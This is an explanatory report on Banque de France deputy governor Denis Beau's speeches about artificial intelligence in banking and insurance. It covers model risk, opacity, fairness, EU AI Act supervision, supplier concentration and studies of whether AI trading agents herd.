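# Denis Beau's speeches on artificial intelligence as a risk to financial stability

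## Who Denis Beau is, what he has said about AI and what gains he expects from it

Denis Beau is First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France, the French central bank, and designated chairman of the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises French banks and insurers. Between June 2024 and September 2026 he gave at least eleven speeches, and published one article, that deal wholly or partly with artificial intelligence in finance. They cover how AI could affect individual firms and financial stability, meaning the whole financial system's ability to keep lending, paying and insuring under stress. He usually begins with the benefits AI could bring to the sector.

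### His posts and the work of the ACPR

Beau joined the Banque de France in 1986 and has been a deputy governor since August 2017, according to *Denis Beau*, a short biography from Salzburg Global. From March 2019 he also chaired the group that studies vulnerabilities for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors risks to the global financial system and makes recommendations. He was reappointed First Deputy Governor on 12 January 2024, according to the Point Zero Forum, a conference on financial technology. He sits on the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) and on the board of the AMF, the French markets regulator.

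Beau's second title includes the word "designated" because the governor of the Banque de France is president of the ACPR and appointed Beau to represent him there. The change of governor in 2026 could therefore also have changed Beau's position. François Villeroy de Galhau left in early June, after thanking Beau, his deputy chair since 2017, in a farewell speech to the authority, *Broadening the horizon* (2026). Emmanuel Moulin was governor and president of the ACPR by the time the Pôle commun ACPR-AMF's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) was published later that month. Beau stayed in office. He gave the speech *Opportunities and risks for CCPs and their overseers in a changing environment* (2026) in Amsterdam on 23 June as First Deputy Governor, and the title pages of two speeches of 9 September list both of his titles. No news of a later change had turned up by early December 2026.

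The ACPR began in 2010 under a shorter name and took its present one in 2013. It licenses banks and insurers, checks that they hold enough capital and cash, polices how they treat customers, fights money laundering and prepares for the failure of an institution. The ACPR's *Rapport annuel 2025* reports 1,046 full-time staff and, at the end of 2025, 653 authorised institutions in banking and 628 in insurance. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, through joint teams that include ACPR staff, and leaves the smaller ones to the ACPR (ACPR, 2025).

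The duties of banks and insurers come from French and European law, not from Beau's speeches. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, republishes many of his speeches for an international audience. Its copy of *Fintechs and innovation as a key to controlling our economic destiny* (2025) carries a notice that the views are the speaker's and not those of the BIS.

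A bank still has good reason to listen to Beau, because he helps to lead the authority that inspects it. In *Cybersécurité*, Beau (2026) said that supervisors act as a lookout and as a catalyst that steers what firms do. They can draw attention to a new risk, as the euro area's banking supervisors had just done by warning large banks about the most capable AI models. They can also set an example through the technology they choose to use themselves. Supervisors can influence firms more formally too. In June 2026 the ACPR wrote to the industry's trade federations with recommendations on cyber security, and Beau repeated their substance in September.

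### The terms and laws behind the speeches

In *The financial supervisor in the age of AI*, Beau (2024) sorted the risks by whether they threaten the soundness of one institution (microprudential) or the system as a whole (macroprudential). Supervisors need both ideas because a practice that is sensible for a single bank can become dangerous when every bank adopts it.

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is one of two European laws that Beau refers to repeatedly. It imposes stricter duties the more an AI system can harm people, with the strictest for uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Beau expects the ACPR to oversee these systems from December 2027. Parliament had not yet approved that role when the ACPR briefed the industry on 1 July 2026 (*Encadrement et surveillance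 de l'IA dans le secteur financier*, 2026).

The other law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and governs IT and cyber risk in finance. It requires firms to manage their IT risks, report major incidents, test their defences and control risks from outside suppliers. It also places the most critical IT suppliers under European oversight.

### The speeches

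The earliest speech on AI found is one Beau gave in Paris on 5 June 2024. He gave three more that year: *Artificial intelligence evolution and outcomes* in Zurich, *Artificial intelligence* in Singapore and *Mastering AI in the financial sector* in Paris. The ACPR's online index, *Speeches by the deputy governors*, lists two more from early 2025: *The foundations of trustworthy AI in the financial sector* and *Regulation and innovation: mutual benefits*. The latter's title sums up his view that good rules help innovation.

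Later in 2025, Beau gave the speech to fintech firms in May, delivered *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision* (2025) in Lisbon, and published a law-journal article, *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (2025). In April 2026 he gave a speech to students in Brest, *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank* (2026). On 9 September he gave two speeches to securities lawyers, *Cybersécurité* and *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Together they devote far more space than his earlier work to cyber attacks and a possible fall in AI investment.

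Some terms in the table recur throughout his speeches. Opacity is the difficulty of understanding why an AI system gave a particular result. Herding means that many market participants make the same trades at the same time, and procyclicality is the tendency of financial behaviour to amplify booms and busts. Supplier dependence means that many institutions rely on the same few providers of AI models, cloud services or hardware. For four speeches, the last column gives the subject in italics instead of a list of risks. A dash marks an audience that the published text or index does not identify.

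| Date | Place | Audience | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Paris | Association Europe Finances Régulations, seminar on AI and supervision | Badly calibrated models; unfair treatment of customers; misuse of personal data; opacity; herding and procyclicality; supplier dependence; cyber attacks |
| 2 July 2024 | Zurich | Point Zero Forum | *Digital trust, data and the cloud* |
| 8 November 2024 | Singapore | — | Errors in the design or use of models; opacity; cyber attacks; payment scams |
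| 11 December 2024 | Paris | Paris financial centre, event on AI | *Mastering AI in finance* |
| 4 February 2025 | Paris | — | *Foundations of trustworthy AI* |
| 5 March 2025 | New York | — | *Regulation and innovation* |
| 21 May 2025 | Paris | Fintech firms, at the France Fintech summit | None specific to AI |
| 27 October 2025 | Lisbon | Conference on AI and financial stability | Supplier dependence; losses from poorly managed systems; harm to consumers; opacity |
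| November 2025 | Article | Readers of *Archives de philosophie du droit* | Badly calibrated models; opacity; bias; cyber attacks |
| 2 April 2026 | Brest | Students of the Institut d'Administration des Entreprises | Supplier dependence; harm to consumers; loss of control over the central bank's own data |
| 9 September 2026 | Paris | Association des avocats en droit boursier (securities lawyers) | Wrong, biased or opaque decisions about customers; cyber attacks; business failures; a disorderly market correction |
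| 9 September 2026 | Paris | The same association | Supplier dependence; loss of in-house expertise; cyber attacks |

### What banks and insurers gain

Beau regularly talks about automating office work. He gave the fintech firms two examples: software that reads the documents in a loan application and software that analyses photographs for an insurance claim. He had gone further in Singapore, describing insurers that can sometimes assess damage to a building from satellite images and then handle the customer's compensation automatically. He also says customers get better service, because a chatbot built on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) can answer questions about their own situation, while older chatbots give general explanations.

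Beau has some direct involvement in fraud prevention as chair of the French observatory for the security of means of payment. Banks have used scoring tools for years to reduce fraud on card payments. In Singapore he argued that, with instant payments spreading fast, the industry should now use AI to secure credit transfers, direct debits and money remittances as well. He acknowledged that fraudsters also use AI, for instance to make deepfakes, but did not estimate whether they or the industry would benefit more.

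These gains matter to a supervisor because they affect profits. In June 2024 Beau reasoned that AI makes institutions more efficient, that efficiency contributes to profitability, and that profitability is "a key factor in their soundness". The last step is ordinary supervisory thinking, because a bank meets losses first out of its earnings and builds up capital by keeping some of those earnings. The earlier steps are less certain. Beau attached a condition each time ("properly harnessed" in Paris, "well-controlled" in Singapore) and put no figure on the effect. Competition could also lead banks to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, which would be welcome but would not make the banks sounder.

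The Banque de France and the ACPR also use AI in their own work. During on-site inspections, the ACPR runs LUCIA, a tool that analyses large volumes of banking transactions to test how well a bank's anti-money-laundering models perform. It has also built Véridic, a language model that reads life insurance products' information documents and sorts the products by complexity. Since 2025, all Banque de France staff have had a general chat assistant for non-sensitive data only.

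### The growth figures

Beau has relied on other people's estimates of AI's gains for the economy as a whole. In Paris and Singapore in 2024, he cited the French AI Commission, chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission estimated that AI could add around 1% a year to French growth over ten years. Compounded, that would leave the economy about 10% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be.

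In Brest in April 2026, Beau cited work by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth in developed countries by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points over the next decade, with a median near 0.7. Over ten years, the low end would raise output by about 1% and the high end by almost 13%. He also cited the OECD's range for France, 0.3 to 1.0 points a year, and a much lower worldwide estimate from Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund. They expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to productivity, which becomes 0.1 to 0.4 points of growth once investment and demand respond.

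The 1% figure is for growth in France and the later 0.7 figure is for productivity in developed countries, so the lower number should not be read as a downgrade. Growth can exceed the productivity gain behind it, as it does in the IMF paper. The two estimates are also not independent, because Aghion contributed to both.

All of these are projections, and so far there is little measured evidence to test them against. The Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but that the economic effects remained limited. The firms expect larger productivity gains within three years. Reuters' *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows* (2026) describes similar results from a survey of 534 heads of mid-sized companies by Bpifrance, the state-backed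 investment bank. It found that 77% said their firms used generative AI, but only 17% of those, or about 70 firms, reported that it saved time.

A ten-year forecast can still prove right after slow early returns, particularly when the technology is changing this quickly. The IMF paper dates from 2025 and the Aghion and Bunel estimate from 2024. In September 2026, Beau was describing AI agents that carry out increasingly complex tasks on their own. He told the same audience that it was still too early to measure the full effects on productivity and jobs. The 1% figure is best taken as a plausible outcome towards the upper end of the published ranges rather than a central forecast.

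### How many French banks and insurers use AI

Beau's evidence on adoption comes from a survey the ACPR carried out in 2025. In Lisbon he said it showed that nearly all banks and insurers in France now operate AI systems, and in September 2026 he specified that they had uses in production, which excludes trials.

The ACPR questioned only 9 institutions in the banking sector and 35 insurers about their current and planned uses of AI, including generative AI. That is a little over 1% of the authorised banking institutions and under 6% of the insurers. These percentages probably understate the survey's coverage, since a few large groups dominate French banking and nine well-chosen respondents could represent most of the market. But the annual report's account of the survey does not explain how the ACPR chose the 44 firms, and it gives no results. "Nearly all" is therefore safest as a statement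 about the firms in the sample. It is likely to hold for large institutions too, but it is more of a guess for several hundred small mutual insurers and specialised lenders.

The AMF, the markets regulator, surveyed 100 market participants, including asset managers, investment firms, listed companies and audit firms. It found that 90% were using AI or planned to within twelve months, but only 54% had uses in production, so the result depends heavily on the question asked. The two surveys cover different firms, so the second does not contradict the first. Neither headline figure distinguishes a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise documents from one that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. For the risks Beau describes, that distinction matters more than the number of users.

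## Opaque and badly calibrated models, and how supervisors should check them

A model that prices every loan can lose a bank money for years if it is wrong. Beau has warned about this kind of failure since June 2024, and most of his proposals on supervision are about detecting it.

### How a wrong model produces systematic losses

Beau gave his fullest account of the mechanism in *The foundations of trustworthy AI in the financial sector* (2025). New and complex modelling techniques lead to more mistakes, either in the design of a system or in the way staff use it. A badly calibrated model, meaning one whose predictions are consistently too high or too low, can cause "systematic losses". Loan officers make mistakes too, but some are too lenient and others too strict, so many of their errors cancel out over thousands of loans. A model applies the same formula to every applicant, so its calibration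 error is in the same direction each time and does not cancel out over many loans.

Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans and loses half of every loan that defaults. Its expected loss is the amount lent, times the default rate, times the share of each defaulted loan that it fails to recover. If its model predicts that 2% of loans will default, the bank expects to lose €10 million. If 3% default, it loses €15 million, so the model has understated losses by €5 million, or 0.5% of the amount lent.

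One such shortfall is unlikely to make a bank fail. But the bank keeps pricing new loans too cheaply, and it attracts more of the borrowers it misjudges, because competitors with better models charge them more. In this way, a calibration error could threaten an institution's long-term viability, as Beau warned in June 2024.

He named two things that make the problem worse. One is that some models adjust their own parameters in real time, which helps them keep up with new data but can also make them drift quickly. He did not explain how, but lending offers a simple example. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that keeps retraining on its own approvals gets no data showing that its refusals were wrong. Jean-Michel Loubès of Inria, the French computer science institute, listed this missing data on refused applicants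 among the sources of bias at the ACPR's industry briefing in July 2026.

The other aggravating factor is opacity. A reviewer may notice that a short formula gives too little weight to existing debts. Nobody can read a network with thousands of interacting parameters that way, so the bank may learn of the error only when borrowers stop paying. The losses are still visible, and a bank can compare predicted with actual defaults every month without understanding the model. The delay in finding errors is most serious where results arrive slowly, as in life insurance or long mortgages, or where economic conditions have changed so much that past accuracy is a poor guide.

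In *Regulation and innovation*, a speech given in New York, Beau (2025) extended the argument from one firm to the whole financial system. He said that errors in AI models or misuse of them could cause large losses, which could spread quickly through the links between financial institutions. He did not say which links, but the obvious ones are loans between banks and holdings of each other's bonds, which leave other banks with losses when one fails. Losses would spread this way only if a very large bank made the error or many banks made the same one, since the €5 million loss in the illustration would fall only on the lender's own shareholders.

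The English text of the Lisbon speech has "systemic losses" where earlier speeches have "systematic". The sentence is about the solvency of individual institutions, so the change is probably a slip rather than a stronger claim.

### Opacity as a failure of governance

In June 2024, Beau gave two reasons to worry about opacity. Customers need to understand automated decisions that affect them, and a firm that poorly understands its systems' decisions "cannot claim to control the risks entailed". The second reason applies even when no customer is involved, for instance when a trading desk uses a model to estimate how much a share price will move. It also makes the firm's managers responsible, regardless of who built the model.

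In December 2024 Beau said that employees who use an AI system every day need to understand its workings and limits well enough to avoid both blind trust and constant mistrust. He said that auditors need more advanced technical explanations to judge performance, reliability and compliance, and that a customer who deals directly with an algorithm is entitled to the reasons for its decision or offer.

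Researchers at the BIS and its Financial Stability Institute, which supports supervisors around the world, have examined how far firms can meet such demands. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining why a model gave a result from understanding its inner workings. Firms often can't understand the inner workings of complex models, so they use techniques that produce explanations after the model has given its result.

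One explanation method, SHAP, divides a result among the inputs. An insurer could tell a driver that 40% of the influence on a premium came from driving history, 30% from the type of vehicle and 20% from location. Another method, LIME, changes the inputs slightly, reruns the model and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, a bank could tell someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at £45,000.

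These explanations can be clear and still be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that an explanation may not match what the model did, that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that there is no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. The reasoning that large language models write out may also not reflect how they reached the answer. A bank could therefore satisfy a customer with an explanation that an auditor ought to reject, which supports Beau's view that the two need different things from an explanation.

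The paper is harder to reconcile with Beau's demand that the supervisor ensure that competent people who understand the algorithms' "inner workings" manage and monitor them. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible for a general-purpose model bought from an outside supplier, because the bank did not train the model and may never learn what data went into it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the UK authorities in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on other companies' models.

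National supervisors have dealt with this differently. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not treat an outside model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. The Japanese guidelines in the same review accept validation based on the best information available.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow a model that falls slightly short on explainability if it clearly performs better than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards, such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. Firms might first have to show how much accuracy the complex model adds, since Canadian work they cite gives reason to doubt that complex models always predict better. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, the supervisor could restrict it to certain types of loan or set a stricter minimum on the result. This approach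 is more workable than requiring full understanding, but it depends on the firm noticing quickly when performance slips. Beau has not said whether he would accept this compromise.

### Fairness

Beau treats fairness as the other new problem. AI can reproduce and strengthen biases in the data, and he warned that banning certain protected variables, such as sex, does not make an algorithm harmless. A July 2026 discussion paper from the ACPR's technology risk team, *L’équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), explains that modern models can infer the excluded variables from others that correlate with them. The paper is not an official ACPR position.

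The ACPR's briefing used a car insurance example from work by Charpentier. In the data, 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women made a claim. A logistic regression model that left out sex still gave noticeably different predictions for men and women when it used only two other variables, and with ten it almost reconstructed sex. Logistic regression is a standard statistical technique that is decades old, so the problem is not confined to the newest AI.

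Deciding what counts as a fair result is harder. Chhun and colleagues describe three families of fairness measures. Independence means approving the same share of loan applicants in each group. Separation means making errors at the same rates in each group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Sufficiency means that the same share of approved borrowers repays in each group. When the groups differ in actual risk, a lender cannot satisfy all three.

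A made-up example shows the conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, but only 60 of 100 in group B, and the bank can tell exactly who they are. To give both groups the same approval rate, it approves 70 from each. It then has to refuse 10 good borrowers in A and lend to 10 people in B who will default. As a result, good borrowers in A are less likely to be approved than good borrowers in B, and approved borrowers in B are less likely to repay than those in A.

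An inspector cannot settle this by testing the model alone. Chhun and colleagues therefore want institutions to choose a measure openly, and to treat the choice as a decision for the whole firm, not just its data scientists. They also distinguish a disparity, which is any systematic difference between groups, from discrimination, which is a difference judged unacceptable in its context. The public consultation on the paper ran until 30 September 2026, and the ACPR planned to publish a summary of the replies by the end of the year.

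### "No cause for alarm"

In December 2024 Beau responded to fears about the burden of the AI Act by telling the Paris financial industry that there was "no cause for alarm", because firms could deal with most AI risks through their existing risk management. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include a risk management process, good data governance, records that auditors can trace, accuracy and cyber security. Beau said banks and insurers already know these requirements from other rules. He made an exception for the technical challenges of explainability and fairness.

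World Commerce Review's *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, which appears to reprint a Financial Stability Institute paper of December 2024, largely agrees. It describes the risks of AI as mostly familiar, but notes that poor explainability makes it harder to judge whether a model is appropriate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are less comfortable, having found that only a few national authorities had specific guidance on managing model risk. That guidance tended to focus on models for calculating capital, and they found it would be difficult for complex AI models to meet. They also note that the FSB's 2024 report counts model risk among the AI-related threats to financial stability.

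Beau's later writing weakens this reassurance. He wrote in his law-journal article that banking and insurance rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but that in practice AI algorithms are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight". The ACPR said more bluntly in July 2026 that it already has the powers but does not yet use them in practice. Existing supervision therefore does not cover most of the problem, even though existing law may well do so. By September 2026 Beau also thought the rules were probably insufficient for frontier models, mainly because of what those models could do in cyber attacks.

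### Fitting the AI Act into banking rules

In Lisbon in October 2025, Beau proposed a way to avoid checking the same thing twice. When a bank reports on its risk management, the supervisor would ask it to add only what is new in the AI Act, such as the risks of discrimination and opacity. If the bank already met European banking rules on internal governance and DORA's rules on cyber risk, supervisors would treat it as meeting the matching parts of the AI Act. The authorities would share information with each other.

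The Act gives this some support. Article 17(4), which Beau cites, lets a financial institution that supplies an AI system meet most of its duty to run a quality management system by following its own sector's governance rules. European supervisors who compared the two sets of rules had also found no major contradictions. But the Act contains few explicit links of this kind, and Beau's broader reading depends partly on guidelines from the European Commission. In October 2025 he expected them within months, yet the ACPR's list of July 2026 still showed no published version.

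The Act's "high-risk" category also covers fewer financial uses of AI than its name might suggest. The table is based on the ACPR's account of the Commission's draft guidelines and the examples in Beau's article.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether an individual is creditworthy | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
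| Setting only the interest rate on a loan | No |
| Detecting fraud, as the main purpose of a system used in lending | No |
| Calculating a bank's capital, where the model has no other use | No |
| Lending to businesses, automated trading, home and car insurance | No |

A system's intended purpose alone determines whether the AI Act classes it as high-risk, so a bank cannot change the classification by having an employee review the results. But a model that only prices loans, like a simple version of the one in the illustration, is not high-risk. The Act therefore does little about the systematic losses that worry Beau as a banking supervisor, and the ACPR has to rely on banking and insurance law to address them.

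The high-risk duties have also been delayed. In February 2025 Beau expected the Act's main effects from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have postponed the duties until technical standards were available. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on a fixed date instead, and the duties for these financial uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date. According to the ACPR, the standards were still missing in July 2026. The duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system were not postponed and apply from 2 August 2026.

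The extra time helps the ACPR, which is still working out how to inspect these systems. Borrowers will have to rely on older laws for protection, including those against discrimination, for another sixteen months.

### Inspections "under-the-hood"

In Lisbon, Beau said supervisors should identify the AI systems that pose significant risks and, where necessary, carry out "under-the-hood" inspections that examine how the algorithm works as well as the paperwork. The ACPR would look at who is responsible for the system and at its performance, robustness, fairness, explainability and cyber security. Beau does not want the ACPR to monitor every AI system continuously.

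The ACPR (2020) outlined a method for doing this. It proposed that auditors first read the source code, data and documentation, then test the system from outside using their own benchmark data and a challenger model, which does the same job and serves as a comparison. In the earlier illustration, a challenger that predicted 3% defaults against the bank's 2% would reveal the discrepancy before any losses occurred. The comparison would not show which model was right, and two models trained on the same incomplete data could share the same error.

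Much of the detail is still missing. From the summer of 2026 the ACPR invited firms to workshops on explainability that used systems already in operation, and it planned a discussion paper for late 2026 or early 2027. It had found in earlier work that explanations can mislead people as well as inform them, and that experts too often treat explainability as purely technical.

Choosing which systems to check based on their risk is sensible, since the ACPR cannot examine every model in detail at more than a thousand institutions. But the choice depends on knowing which systems firms run and what they use them for, and an opaque model that looks routine could be missed. In July 2026, the ACPR was still designing its process for collecting that information and rating the risks. Beau also acknowledged that recruiting specialists would be difficult and that supervisors would need help from research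 institutes.

### Does regulation help innovation?

Beau told an industry audience in Paris in February 2025 that regulating AI risks is good for competitiveness in the long run, because lasting innovation depends on trust, which is impossible without regulation. In New York a month later, he added the more practical argument that if supervisors leave questions about explainability and fairness unanswered, firms do not know what the law requires and put off decisions.

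The New York argument has reasonable support. Chhun and colleagues report that French banks and insurers in the ACPR's 2025 fairness workshops strongly expected the authorities to clarify the rules. The evidence on trust is more indirect. The Banque de France's *Artificial intelligence challenges for the financial system* (2024) lists trust and transparency among the main obstacles to wider use of generative AI, along with data privacy and a shortage of skilled staff. This shows that a lack of trust can hold firms back, but not that regulation supplies the trust.

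Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, report that some supervisors have begun to recognise that very strict explainability requirements could block useful innovation. If a bank cannot use a better model to calculate its capital, it has less reason to develop one. Nearly all the firms in the ACPR's 2025 survey were also using AI well before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, so adoption in general did not have to wait for the Act. The ACPR says institutions use AI most outside the high-risk areas, perhaps because they are cautious about the coming rules or because office work is easier to automate than loan decisions. Beau offers no comparison between countries or periods that would show which explanation is right, so his long-run claim remains a belief about the future.

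The AI Act has also created some of the uncertainty he wants to remove. The ACPR told the industry that it is still unclear whether linear and logistic regression count as AI under the Act. If they do, the high-risk duties could apply to ordinary credit-scoring formulas. European banking and insurance supervisors, including the ECB, tried and failed to resolve this through the Digital Omnibus, then raised it in the consultation on the Commission's guidelines. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), the banks' lobby, welcomed the Omnibus as a chance to address key issues with the Act and made further recommendations, according to GFMA (2026), the newsletter of its global federation.

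Finance Watch, a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform in citizens' interest, thinks the rules are too weak. The blog notice *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025) describes a March 2025 report by its chief economist, Thierry Philipponnat, on how to trust a black box. Table.Media's *Finance Watch* (2025) reported that the group wanted a wider AI Act and clear rules on who is liable for harm. MLex's *Don’t delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the group called for the Act to class AI in all retail financial services as high-risk.

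Finance Watch's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to an FSB consultation, argues that financial regulation assumes someone can trace each decision to a cause and hold a person responsible for it. The paper says AI finds correlations across many cases and gives no clear reason for any one of them, so voluntary good practice will not be enough.

The argument about correlation is too broad, because it also applies to traditional methods. Insurers have always priced by statistical association, and a traditional credit score does not establish why a particular person will default. The argument about opacity is stronger, because a person can read a traditional score's formula and challenge it. The argument about opacity also counts directly against Beau's view that existing risk management, with a few additions, is adequate.

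Beau has replied to critics of regulation by calling for "simplifying, not deregulating", the phrase he used in New York. In *Innovate to simplify, simplify before innovating*, Beau (2025) accepted that European financial rules have become too complex and costly, sometimes at the expense of innovation. He said that most of the rules had good reasons behind them and that the problem is how they have accumulated. In May 2025, he promised that the ACPR would try to add as little as possible to the existing burden when it enforces the AI Act.

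This is a fair answer to a bank worried about duplicate paperwork, and the Lisbon plan makes it somewhat more concrete. It does not address Finance Watch's complaint about which models firms may use at all. Beau wants firms to understand their models and supervisors to look inside them, but he has not said how opaque a model would have to be before the ACPR told a bank to stop using it.

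## Similar models and few suppliers

In June 2024 Beau named two ways AI could threaten the financial system as a whole. If traders use the same types of tools, herding could increase and make markets more volatile and procyclical. If most institutions buy ready-made AI systems, they could all come to depend on the same few suppliers. He pointed out that the main suppliers of generative AI also dominated cloud computing.

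Beau repeated both warnings in New York in March 2025 and said the concentration was in specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. In September 2026 he devoted a speech to dependence and did not mention herding.

### Why similarity matters

Beau did not explain how similar tools would unsettle a market, but simple statistics show part of it. Suppose N firms each estimate what a bond is worth. Each firm's error has a standard deviation of s, which is roughly its typical size. Any two firms' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of all the estimates then has an error with a standard deviation of

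s × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

The following example does not come from the speeches. Suppose 100 firms each make an estimate with a typical error of €1. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 10 cents, because estimates that are too high offset those that are too low. If r is 0.5, the average is off by about 71 cents, roughly the same as for two firms with independent errors. With 1,000 firms and the same correlation, it would still be off by about 71 cents.

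*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly finds that when AI agents are built on one general-purpose model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk that comes from that model.

The formula covers mistakes at a single moment, so it doesn't fully explain procyclicality. Suppose many funds use models that estimate risk from recent price swings. When prices fall, the risk estimates rise and the funds sell. Their sales push prices down further, which raises the estimates again. If the funds use different models, some funds buy while others sell, which weakens this feedback loop.

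### General-purpose or specialised models

Beau said in June 2024 that neither risk was inevitable. He thought both depended mainly on whether general-purpose models became the norm for all uses. If they did, the market could become a natural monopoly or oligopoly, in which one company or a few can serve everyone more cheaply than many could. He expected no such concentration if specialised models dominated. In Zurich a month later, he asked whether smaller, well-trained models could match the large ones at financial tasks.

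The market has since met his condition only in part. General-purpose models have spread quickly through office work, as the Banque de France's figures on French firms show, but less quickly through trading. Cook (2025), speaking as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* that many important markets already rely heavily on algorithms, but that generative AI brings new challenges. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has reminded its members that they must be able to explain and reproduce what their algorithms do there. Cook thought such rules might limit the use of generative AI to place trades directly.

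No single supplier has taken over the market, which looks more like an oligopoly. The Federal Reserve experiment described below used models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports that this model intensified automation in asset management.

Beau's condition may also matter less than he suggested. A bank can adapt a general-purpose model to a single task, and the result will look specialised while keeping many of the original's weaknesses. A company can also sell one specialised risk model to every bank in the market. The formula depends on how far the models' errors coincide, and specialised models can still make the same errors.

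### Do language models herd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tests whether language models copy one another. It repeats a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with AI models.

Eight traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price adjusts after each trade. Traders state in advance what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so a trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal. Hansen and Lee ran the game with two Anthropic models and one each from Meta and Amazon, then averaged the results.

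| | AI models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, where this was always best | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own signal, where copying sometimes paid | 97% | 51% |
| Ignored their signal | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did trade regardless of their signal, they went against the crowd, partly because they overlooked what the earlier trades revealed. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, one model bought despite a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30.

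The models copied more when the researchers told them that copying can be profitable. In the version of the game where copying was sometimes profitable, this raised the share of decisions in which they copied from zero to 47%. A bank that tunes a model for profit could therefore bring back some of the copying that the basic models avoided.

Beau was worried that traders would act alike because their tools are alike, which can happen even if nobody copies anybody. Hansen and Lee's experiment does not test this directly, and they say they leave the problem to others, but one of their side tests is relevant. When they changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If every trader in a market had used the older model, they would all have made the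 same mistake at once. This supports Beau's warning, although it is a laboratory result from models that newer ones have since replaced.

Real markets also offer less private information than the game does. In a discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu objects that almost everything an AI system can see is public. If all the models read the same news, a model that relies on its own reading may still trade like the rest. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song links herding to this kind of overlap among models that retrieve information.

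*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models kept prices near an asset's underlying value in a type of market where people have produced bubbles and crashes, but that the models' final portfolios were more alike than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that such stability may reflect how few kinds of agent researchers have tested. In its six-agent market, behavior varied widely between models, and the paper warns that adding a new kind of agent does not necessarily reduce volatility. This complicates Beau's case for diversifying the tools.

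Anand and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund, where withdrawing becomes more attractive as others do it. Simple algorithms that learn by trial and error, a type already common in algorithmic trading, tended to act together. When the fund could default, they withdrew too often even if it was sound, because they had learned from a few bad outcomes to avoid staying invested. Language models with identical instructions made different predictions about the other investors, and only some withdrew. In this setting the general-purpose models coordinated less than the narrow algorithms, the reverse of what Beau's condition would suggest. The language models did act together once each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund.

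### The theoretical case

Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, had linked Beau's two risks before he spoke. Their 2023 paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argues that AI companies need computing power, skilled staff and data, all of which are scarce, and that large companies get more out of them than small ones. A few vendors may therefore end up dominating the market, which would make institutions' tools more alike and booms and busts larger. On this account, dependence on a few suppliers is a cause of herding as well as a separate risk.

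In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) built a formal model of a crisis based on the fact that an investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first. AI systems that use the same data and react quickly can reach the same conclusion at almost the same time. A market can then go from calm to a run with little warning, and crises become faster and more severe.

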